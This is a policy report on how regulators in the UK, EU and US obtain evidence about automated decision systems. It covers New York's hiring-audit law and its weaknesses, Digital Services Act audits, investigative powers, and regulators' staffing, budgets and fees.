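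California has specific rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties concerning it. These duties apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a decision about them.

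In California, businesses must write a risk assessment before they use personal data in certain risky ways. For activities that began before the rules took effect, they have until the end of 2027. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, or the attorney general can demand the full assessment, and the business then has 30 days to hand it over. CalPrivacy can also audit a business without warning and issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence.

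California's rules on automated decisions have two large gaps. They don't apply if an employee understands the model's output, considers other information and has the authority to overrule the model, even if she agrees with it nearly every time. An investigator would need the override records to tell whether the human involvement was real. The state's privacy law also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of a lender's data. For a case like Earnest's, the older laws on lending and consumer protection would be more useful.

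Job applicants have better protection. Since October 2025, separate California civil rights rules have required employers to keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years, so an investigator can reconstruct a decision years later. New York City's hiring law relies on private auditors instead.

### Colorado's law and the federal attempts to override it

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies that used high-risk systems to assess them for discrimination every year and to give the assessments to the attorney general within 90 days of a request. Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

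The replacement drops the compulsory assessments, so investigators will more often have to test for themselves whether a model treats groups differently. It requires companies to tell people when an important decision uses automated technology, to explain an unfavourable result, and to keep records of their compliance. This should make it easier for people to learn that a model was involved.

Federal pressure added to the uncertainty. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's law by name. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, put some of their broadband funding at risk, and required officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the Colorado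 law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order mainly makes new state rules riskier to pass and more expensive to defend. General laws such as those Massachusetts used against Earnest are less exposed, because they apply to a lender whether it uses a model or human staff. A federal act that barred states from regulating AI could still affect them if it were broad enough.

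### How the two countries compare

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General or sectoral power | The ICO covers almost every use of personal data; Ofcom's section 100 covers online safety | The FTC covers most businesses, but not banks; states add general and specialised laws |
| Reach to third parties | The ICO can demand information from anyone when it suspects a breach; Ofcom can ask anyone who appears to hold what it needs | The FTC can send an investigative demand to anyone likely to have relevant evidence |
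| Right to test a live system | Ofcom can order tests and watch remotely; the ICO can watch processing on the premises and require an expert's report | The FTC Act has no express right; the FTC can demand documents and written reports |
| Sanction for refusal | ICO: up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover; Ofcom: up to £18 million or 10% | A court order, with penalties for contempt; a small daily penalty for ignoring a study order |

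British and American regulators differ least in their powers over third parties. After a loan refusal, regulators in either country could question the data broker, the model's vendor and the lender, although if the lender were a bank, the FTC would have to leave it to another American regulator.

The lack of a right to test matters little if a regulator has complete records and only wants to measure a fairness gap, but it matters much more if the regulator suspects the records are false. An American regulator might get a live test by agreement or by demanding a written report of the results, but the company would then run the model itself.

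British regulators can impose sanctions faster than American ones because they can fine a company without first persuading a judge. The company can still appeal or challenge the demand itself. Ofcom sent the three platforms their notices in February 2026, and the High Court did not rule until the end of October. A regulator that needs last month's scores should therefore make sure the company preserves them before any dispute over access begins.

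## Do compulsory audits by private auditors work?

A regulator with no right to test a model can still get it tested, and read the report, if the law makes the company hire an auditor. New York City has required such audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them of the largest platforms and search engines. New York's results have been poor so far. Few employers have published an audit, and the published ones often don't show how an employer's own applicants fared. The city agency in charge also missed most of the problems that a later review found.

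### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool and what it assesses. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

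The auditor first calculates the share of each group that the tool selects. The groups are the sexes, the main racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 45% of White applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. The fairness gap, or difference between the two rates, is 15 percentage points. Rates of 3% and 4.5% would give the same ratio but a gap of only 1.5 points, so a reader needs the rates as well as the ratio.

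American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 may keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

Many tools score applicants, and the employer chooses the cut-off. The auditor of such a tool counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the interview rates are 14% for men and 6% for women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.43, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

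### How employers drop out of view

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. A later search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered the period up to November 2024 and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to manage applications.

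The other 373 employers in the first study had not necessarily broken the law. Some might not use automated tools, and much application software only stores and sorts CVs. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

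Suppose an employer bases its decisions on a score, a CV review and an interview. It needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The employer decides which case applies and doesn't have to file its reasoning with anyone. An applicant who finds no audit on the website can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". To find out, the regulator would have to examine how recruiters actually use the scores, the kind of investigation that private audits were meant to spare it.

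Employers may also have a reason to stay silent. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the researchers suspect that companies publish good results and withhold bad ones, which could attract lawsuits. Companies' lawyers may therefore advise that ignoring the law is less risky than complying. At $1,500 a day, a year-long violation could cost almost $550,000, but that penalty does not deter employers who expect never to be caught.

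Published results are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the 2024 study's reports were above 0.8. In their larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the 2024 reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, then 71% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio for a small group may therefore be due to chance.

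### What the published audits leave out

The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a reliable test, but it can hide discrimination by a single employer. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine of them select 40% of both sexes, and the tenth selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.4. Across all ten, the tool selects 41% of the men and 38% of the women, a ratio of 0.93. Any of the employers, including the tenth, could post that figure.

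Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share some underlying results.

If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data" instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so the result provides no information about the tool.

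Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 33% (40 of 120) and the ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them instead, the rate would be 50% (60 of 120) and the ratio would be 1.

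Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%, which still makes a reported pass doubtful in many cases.

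Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors had evidently left a group out when they chose the rate to divide by. Two auditors could therefore publish different results from the same records. If a small group has a selection rate of 60% and two larger groups have rates of 45% and 30%, the lowest ratio is 0.50 with the small group included and 0.67 without it.

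### The Comptroller's review of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits, describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits.

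The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The violations were only suspected, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

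All 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published an audit, so the department's review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing. For those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better phone routing would help, but an applicant who doesn't know that a tool scored her can't complain about it.

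The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to consult the technology office and to ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

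WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. A team of analysts could recalculate the ratios in published audits, and the department can use its subpoena power to ask silent employers how they use their tools.

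### The yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit. Under Article 37, a designated platform or search engine must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society.

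The auditor must describe its methods and give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*). A negative opinion must come with recommendations and a timetable for carrying them out. The auditor must also report anything it could not examine. This makes an Article 37 report more informative than a New York summary, which can be little more than a table of ratios.

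To protect auditors' independence, the Act also bars a company from hiring an auditor that sold it related services in the previous year, using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row, or paying a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor. Hartmann and colleagues call audits by paid contractors "second-party" audits, and reserve "third-party" for audits by people with no contract with the company, such as regulators, journalists and academic researchers. They argue that researchers and civil society groups should have access too, because large companies may use their market power to influence the auditors they hire.

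Even an independent auditor with good access can struggle to establish what a system did months earlier. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the audit period. If TikTok changed its recommender system in March and an auditor tested it in June, the results would be weak evidence of what users saw in February. A reliable record of every version would solve much of this problem. An auditor can't order a platform to preserve such records, but the Commission can, as it did with X.

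Outsiders can't easily tell what the Commission has done with the reports. It opened its first cases against X, TikTok and Meta before the first yearly audits were due in August 2024, so those audits can't have prompted the cases. The Commission does rely on auditors to check that companies keep their promises, as in X's compliance plan.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Private auditors add capacity and expertise. A city agency can't examine the hiring tools of thousands of employers, but auditing firms can share the work. Gerchick and colleagues could attribute audits to 11 such firms. Specialist firms employ people who know how to test models, and the companies that use the tools pay for the audits. A regulator with a small staff could then concentrate on reports that look suspicious.

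An auditor that reports bad results may lose the client. Gerchick and colleagues looked at one firm's published audits and found none that failed a tool, even though some lacked demographic data for most applicants. The firm may have been lenient, or clients may have kept bad results private. Outsiders can't tell which when the client both chooses the auditor and decides whether to publish.

Selective use of data can also produce a good result. Suppose a tool's impact ratio is close to 0.8, so that half of all possible samples put it below that threshold. An auditor who tries five independent samples and reports the best one will get a ratio above 0.8 97% of the time. Auditors told researchers that New York's loose rules could encourage such cherry-picking.

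New York's audits are also narrow. They cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and they test one tool at a time even if an employer uses several. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects more broadly to making audits the centre of AI policy. But most of the faults in New York come from the design of its law, and legislators could correct them.

Dependence on a company can affect an investigation even when the company pays no fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, led the 2026 inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face break-in. The incident did not involve inferences about people, but the terms of the inquiry show what access by invitation can involve. The three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning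 and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a similar reason to soften a report, and may be less open about it.

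Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators who work inside a company with deep access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A law can reduce this trade-off by giving outside auditors a right to access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### Possible repairs

Under accreditation, only approved firms could carry out compulsory audits. The accrediting body could require a common formula, ban invented scores and withdraw approval from firms that do poor work. This would improve skill and consistency, but accredited auditors would still depend on their clients for future contracts.

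The regulator could remove that dependence by assigning the auditor itself and paying a fixed fee from a fund to which companies contribute. Good evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on compulsory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

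The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Hiring audits are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, because two competent auditors can disagree about which applicants to count. A regulator would need to specify the method before it could fairly accuse an auditor of getting the wrong answer.

Even a small number of repeat audits by the regulator could be effective. If a firm doctors ten audits a year and the regulator repeats a random 10% of all audits, the regulator has a 65% chance of repeating at least one of the doctored ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It would need the original records to repeat an audit, not just the published summary.

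Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and in a standard format. They spent hundreds of hours finding the New York audits, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They also want audits to cover more groups.

None of this would affect an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply to it. To close that gap, the city could require all employers that use a hiring tool to register the tool and, if they claim an exemption, to explain how much weight they give its output. False statements would then be a violation that the department could prove from the employer's own records.

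The city council is considering two other changes. Hoodline reports that a bill from May 2026 would create an office within the department to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Another, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Tomkowitz (2026) objects in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that this would amount to advance approval and would cover low-risk software too. The Chamber would limit the duty to high-risk uses and replace approval with a documented risk assessment.

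The objection about low-risk software is reasonable, since auditors who have to validate every customer service chatbot will have less time for hiring tools. But a risk assessment written by the employer would be a step backwards unless the department could demand the data behind it. Validation before sale would take place before any employer had chosen a cut-off or run its own applicants through the tool, so someone would still have to test how those applicants were affected.

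## What staff, money and equipment does a regulator need?

Testing how a hiring tool affected an employer's own applicants takes knowledge of law, statistics and how companies store their data. Few people have all three, so a regulator needs a team. The main British regulators had more money for this in 2025/26 than the year before, while the American federal agencies were planning or facing deep cuts. Money is only part of the problem, because some regulators lack the legal power to get the evidence and others have the power but seldom use it.

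### The tasks in an investigation

Suppose a regulator suspects a lender of disadvantaging an ethnic minority. Its investigation will involve roughly six tasks.

| Task | Skills | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the legal question | Discrimination or data protection law, some statistics | Measuring a gap that the law doesn't prohibit |
| Drafting the data request | Law, data engineering | Asking for "the algorithm" and receiving a brochure |
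| Securing and cleaning the data | Data engineering, security | Reading a missing income as an income of zero |
| Testing the system | Statistics, machine learning | Treating a chance difference as discrimination |
| Interviewing the engineers | Software experience, interviewing | Accepting a description of how the system should work |
| Defending the result in court | Litigation, clear explanation | Being unable to reproduce a figure |

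The legal question comes first because it determines which data the team needs. To prove indirect discrimination, the team needs decisions for whole groups. To prove that the lender had no legal basis for using certain data, the team needs records of where the data came from, and the decisions matter much less.

*Charting a way forward for the use of data science* (Graef, Laitenberger and Prüfer, 2024) reports how Stefan Hunt of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, divides technical skills. Data scientists analyse the data, and data engineers store, format and protect it. Specialists in "technology insight" explain to lawyers what a technology does and why it matters for the case. Specialists in behavioural insight study how people make decisions. They could have tested, for example, whether General Motors' customers noticed that one button also enrolled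 them in Smart Driver.

Hunt thought technology insight brought the highest immediate return, because a little of it can greatly improve a team's understanding. For a small regulator's first technical hire, someone who can read a model's documentation and tell the lawyers what to ask for might therefore be a better choice than someone who builds models.

### How a company can answer without informing

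Suppose a regulator asks a lender whether its model uses ethnicity. The lender truthfully answers no, but the model uses postcode, which the regulator didn't ask about.

A regulator can miss a disparity if its request for data is too narrow. Suppose 10,000 people from the minority and 10,000 from the majority apply for loans. Before the model scores anyone, a simple rule rejects 2,000 minority applicants and 500 majority applicants. The model then approves 60% of the remaining applicants in each group. If the regulator asks for "all applications scored by the model", it will find no gap in approval rates. Across all applicants, the rates are 48% for the minority and 57% for the majority, a gap of 9 percentage points.

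A data engineer would expect a filter of this kind and would word the request to include it. A better request might ask for:

- one row for every application received between two dates, including those the lender rejected before scoring or the applicant withdrew
- the outcome at each stage, with the date and the model version
- a description of every field, its units and its code for a missing value
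- the total number of applications according to the accounts department, so that the regulator can check that none are missing
- a file that a computer can read, not scanned pages

A lender can also reply that it doesn't have the information. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) observes that some companies choose not to study their own systems. It argues that agencies should be able to order a company to create the evidence, for instance by running an experiment on its own website. Ofcom has a power of this kind in online safety, but few other regulators do.

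Graef and colleagues describe data scientists who help draft requests and then attend meetings with the company, where they can check technical statements on the spot. If a lender says it can't rerun last March's model because the model retrains every week, a lawyer might accept this, but an engineer would ask whether the lender keeps backups of the old weights.

Interviews need similar preparation. Cohen and colleagues warn that organisation charts at technology companies are often outdated or nonexistent. They suggest asking how work passes from one team to the next, and when one team can overrule another. The regulator can then learn which engineer chose the lender's threshold and who approved it.

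If the case reaches court, the lender's experts will try to reproduce the regulator's figures. Graef and colleagues point out that this is harder with machine learning than with conventional statistics, because an algorithm that keeps learning can produce a different result a month later. The regulator should therefore store a fixed copy of the data, code and settings, and have a second analyst reproduce the figures before the lender's experts try.

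The second analyst should also be free to disagree. Since 2003, the European Commission's competition department has had a team of economists who help investigators with their analysis and give the commissioner an independent opinion before the Commission adopts a decision. A data science unit could fill both roles.

### Budgets and staff in 2025 and 2026

The British figures below come from Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) and the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026). The figures for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) come from its annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*. The American figures date from 2025 and reflect what was planned or under way then. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is important for credit models because it supervises large American banks and other lenders.

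| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Budget of £227.6m in 2025/26, up from £213.5m | 1,682 full-time equivalents in 2025/26 |
| ICO | Spending of £106.4m in 2025/26, up from £91.8m | Staff costs of £79.6m in 2025/26, up from £72.5m |
| EDPB | Budget of €8.8m in 2025 | 47 in 2025 |
| European Commission | Platform fees and the EU budget | About 200 planned for the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025; more than 125 in the AI Office in 2025 |
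| FTC | $383.6m requested for fiscal year 2026, down from $425.7m | About 1,100 planned for 2026, down from about 1,300 |
| CFPB | Legal limit on funding cut in July 2025 from about $823m to $446m | About 1,700 in early 2025 |

Ofcom's growth has come mainly from online safety, whose budget rose from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26. The budget for Ofcom's older duties grew by about 3% over the same period, less than inflation.

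Ofcom had 27 people in data science and data analyst roles in July 2026, about 1.6% of its workforce, according to its reply to a member of the public (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The request covered job titles containing the word "data", so the figure probably leaves out many engineers and technology specialists. Ofcom has separate teams for online safety technology and for behavioural research, but the 27 data staff also have to support its work on broadband, broadcasting, post and radio spectrum.

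The cost of a single investigation is modest by comparison. Ofcom spends about £91,000 a year per full-time employee, so a team of two lawyers, two data specialists and an investigator would cost about £455,000 for a year. Ofcom fined Meta almost exactly the same amount in November 2026 for giving inaccurate answers.

The EDPB's 47 staff coordinate the national data protection authorities, which carry out the investigations and have their own budgets. The head of its secretariat, Isabelle Vereecken, says in the EDPB's report that staffing levels "no longer match our real needs", although she secured an increase for 2026. The EDPB had already warned in September 2022 that a lack of resources was putting the enforcement of people's data protection rights at risk.

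In April 2025, leaders of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss all but about 200 of its staff, and the employees' union fought the dismissals in court. An agency that spends months in such a dispute can't easily recruit data scientists, even if it keeps its budget.

### Pay and the loss of staff to industry

AI companies can pay an experienced engineer several times what a regulator pays. At Ofcom, median pay including bonuses and benefits was £65,774 in 2025/26, and a quarter of staff earned more than £89,836. Even so, 7.6% of its staff left during the year, a lower share than in previous years.

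Ofcom's overall turnover rate doesn't show whether it is keeping its technical experts. If five of its 27 data specialists resigned, Ofcom would lose 19% of that group, but overall turnover would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. Regulators should publish turnover separately for technical staff, because losing the one person who understands a lender's data can delay a case by months.

Whether data scientists stay depends on the work as well as the pay. Graef and colleagues argue that data scientists get bored if they have to follow every legal step of one case, and that a central unit can offer them more varied work. The CMA has such a unit, which lends staff to case teams as needed.

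### Where should the specialists work?

The CMA employs its own technical specialists in a unit it announced in 2018. They learn the law and markets the CMA deals with, and case teams can ask them for help without going through another organisation. The drawback of this model is that every regulator has to recruit its own team, and a small one may manage to hire only one or two people.

France set up a shared team, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), in August 2020. It belongs to no single regulator and helps any French regulator or ministry that asks. In 2022 it helped the French data protection authority demonstrate a way for websites to check a visitor's age without learning who the visitor is. Graef and colleagues recommend this model for countries that are just starting, because it concentrates scarce skills and lets the same experts study a technology from several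 legal angles. As regulators gain experience, they may want their own specialists.

A shared state team could be awkward in a case like the Toeslagen affair, because a data protection authority investigating a ministry's fraud model would be relying on experts who also work for ministries. The authority would need a guarantee that nobody in government could withdraw the experts or read their findings early.

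The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency does similar work for the whole EU. It is part of the European Commission's research service and helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. Much of its work is for confidential investigations, so outsiders can't judge how much it has contributed. A national authority investigating a local lender can't simply ask the centre for help, because it serves the Commission.

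The EDPB instead hires outside experts for particular projects through its Support Pool of Experts. In 2025 it published the results of seven projects and launched nine more. The published results included a guide to testing AI systems for bias, a report on the privacy risks of language models, two training courses and an updated tool for inspecting websites. These help authorities that have no specialists, but they are general guidance and software, not tests of a particular company's model. Publication can also take months. The expert finished the guide on bias in March 2024, but the EDPB didn't publish it until January 2025.

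National authorities also work together directly. In 2025, 32 of them asked 764 organisations how they handle requests to delete personal data. A shared questionnaire is a cheap way to cover many organisations, but it relies on honest answers. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) discussed the more ambitious idea of letting the authority that receives a complaint lend resources to the one leading the case. This would help with large technology companies, whose European headquarters are concentrated in a few countries.

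Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the CMA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Ofcom's budget for 2025/26 included £1.1 million for the forum and its AI hub. The forum has tested a service that helps companies developing new products deal with several regulators at once, and is piloting a library of digital rules. In 2022 it published a paper on how regulators could audit algorithms. Most of this work helps companies comply and regulators learn from each other. The forum has no powers of investigation, so each member has to obtain its own evidence.

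Cohen and colleagues propose a much stronger system for the United States, in which a federal oversight board would advise other agencies, demand information from companies itself, and keep supervisors permanently at the most important platforms. A second board would oversee private auditors. The proposal dates from January 2024, and Congress has not created either board. The plan would give small agencies expertise they could never afford, but it would also put that expertise in one place, where a hostile administration could cut it all at once.

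Regulators can share some resources, such as monitoring software, without creating a new institution. According to Graef and colleagues, commercial monitoring tools seldom meet regulators' needs, so regulators have to write their own. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and publishing the code lets others find its mistakes.

### Data rooms and computing power

The equipment for auditing an ordinary credit model is cheap. A dataset of 2 million applications, each with 200 fields of 8 bytes, would take up 3.2 gigabytes and fit on a laptop.

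A regulator that holds data on the finances of 2 million people needs a secure data room, which can be a physical room or a closed computer system. Analysts work on the data inside it, the system records who opened which file, and a colleague checks every result before it leaves. Graef and colleagues note that regulators, like the companies they investigate, have to follow the GDPR. Most of the money goes to the engineers who build and run the system.

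Language models need more computing power. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so the regulator would have to buy or rent specialised hardware to run it. Sending questions to a model that the company hosts is much cheaper. If an auditor tested a recruitment assistant on 50,000 CVs of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, processing the CVs would cost $500 at $5 per million tokens. Long answers or many repeated tests would cost more, but the audit could still fit within an ordinary research budget. Computing power therefore isn't a serious obstacle for most fairness audits, unless the regulator needs the model's internals or can't trust the version the company hosts.

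Regulators need storage to investigate websites, because a program that collects prices or advertisements from web pages usually collects only what is there today. A regulator that starts collecting after a complaint can't recover last year's prices, so it has to decide in advance which markets to watch.

Ofcom spent £26.1 million on information technology in 2025/26, 17% more than the year before, mainly because it invested in systems for its new duties. Information technology made up 12% of its spending, compared with 69% for staff.

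### Who pays?

The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to recover its online safety costs from the companies it regulates, as Ofcom's *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* explains. Until the first invoices, due in September 2026, Ofcom is funding this work from radio spectrum licence fees.

A company pays Ofcom a fee if its *qualifying worldwide revenue*, the money it earns anywhere in the world from the regulated service, is at least £250 million a year. It is exempt if less than £10 million of its revenue comes from the UK. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Ofcom expected to charge between 0.02% and 0.03% of qualifying worldwide revenue. A company with £10 billion in such revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million a year. Ofcom may not make a profit, and it carries any surplus over to the next year.

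In May 2026, Meta asked the High Court to review Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fees. If nearly all of Meta's revenue of about $200 billion qualifies, its annual fee would be $40 million to $60 million, which could cover around half of Ofcom's online safety budget. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* explains that the dispute also affects fines, which can be far larger, because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of the same worldwide revenue. For a company that earns £100 billion worldwide and £5 billion in Britain, the maximum fine is £10 billion under Ofcom's method but would be £500 million if only British revenue counted.

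At the hearing in October, Ofcom defended its method as a "careful balance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). If Meta wins, Ofcom should still be able to recover its costs, because the Act requires it to, but other companies would pay a larger share. Ofcom will send invoices for 2027/28 from April 2027, according to its *Online safety fees*.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges large platforms a fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however large it is. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left intact the principle that platforms pay for their supervision,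 and it kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

The ICO also depends on a fee, but almost every organisation that uses personal data has to pay it. The fee brought in £98.0 million in 2025/26, up from £73.8 million, while government funding fell from £17.1 million to £7.9 million. Since February 2025 the highest rate has been £3,763 a year. The ICO can therefore spend years investigating a multinational platform whose annual fee covers less than a week's pay for the investigating team.

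The ICO also keeps a small part of the fines it collects, which came to £4.4 million in 2025/26, or 4% of its income. At that level, it has little reason to prefer cases that bring in money over cases that help people, though a regulator that depended on fines would. Fines are also unreliable income. The ICO issued £33.8 million of them in 2025/26, and companies were still appealing against £18.3 million in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

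### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators have used machine learning mainly to decide what to investigate. Graef and colleagues report that the FCA used clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups, to find patterns among customers who repeatedly overdrew their bank accounts. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission used clustering to group traders by behaviour. In both cases, an official can examine the groups before anyone accuses a company of wrongdoing.

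AI could also save a great deal of time in reading documents. Suppose a company hands over 200,000 internal messages, and a language model picks out 20,000 as relevant. Officials should then check what it discarded. If they read 300 random messages from the other 180,000 and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discarded messages are relevant:

upper limit ≈ 3 / number of messages checked = 3 / 300 = 1%

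But 1% of 180,000 messages is 1,800, and one of them might be the email in which an engineer warned about postcodes. Officials can use the model to find evidence quickly, but they can't be sure that they have found all of it.

Graef and colleagues accept less transparency in a tool that only raises an alarm than in one whose results go to court. This seems right as long as someone investigates before acting on the alarm.

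### Is money really the bottleneck?

Three limits determine how many investigations a regulator completes:

completed cases = the smallest of (cases the law allows, cases its leaders open, cases its staff can finish)

Suppose the law allows a regulator to bring 40 cases, its leaders open 10, and its staff can finish 6. Doubling the staff would give them the capacity to finish 12, but they would complete only 10 because no more are open. Further hiring would not increase that number until the leaders opened more cases.

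The 2025/26 accounts of two British regulators don't suggest that money was their tightest limit. The ICO ended the year with a surplus of £5.5 million and returned £0.9 million of its government grant. In its accounts for February, the ICO (2026) explained that its staff costs were below budget for much of the year because it had started the year with many vacancies. Ofcom spent £4.6 million less than its budget, mainly because it didn't need the money it had set aside for lawsuits and unforeseen costs.

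However, a surplus in one year doesn't prove that a regulator has enough money. The ICO's surplus came partly from unexpected fines, and because that income may not recur, the ICO can't safely use it to hire permanent staff. Its budget also reflects the work it planned, which may be less than the public needs. The accounts suggest that recruitment takes time, so a sudden increase in funding may not produce more investigations for a year or two.

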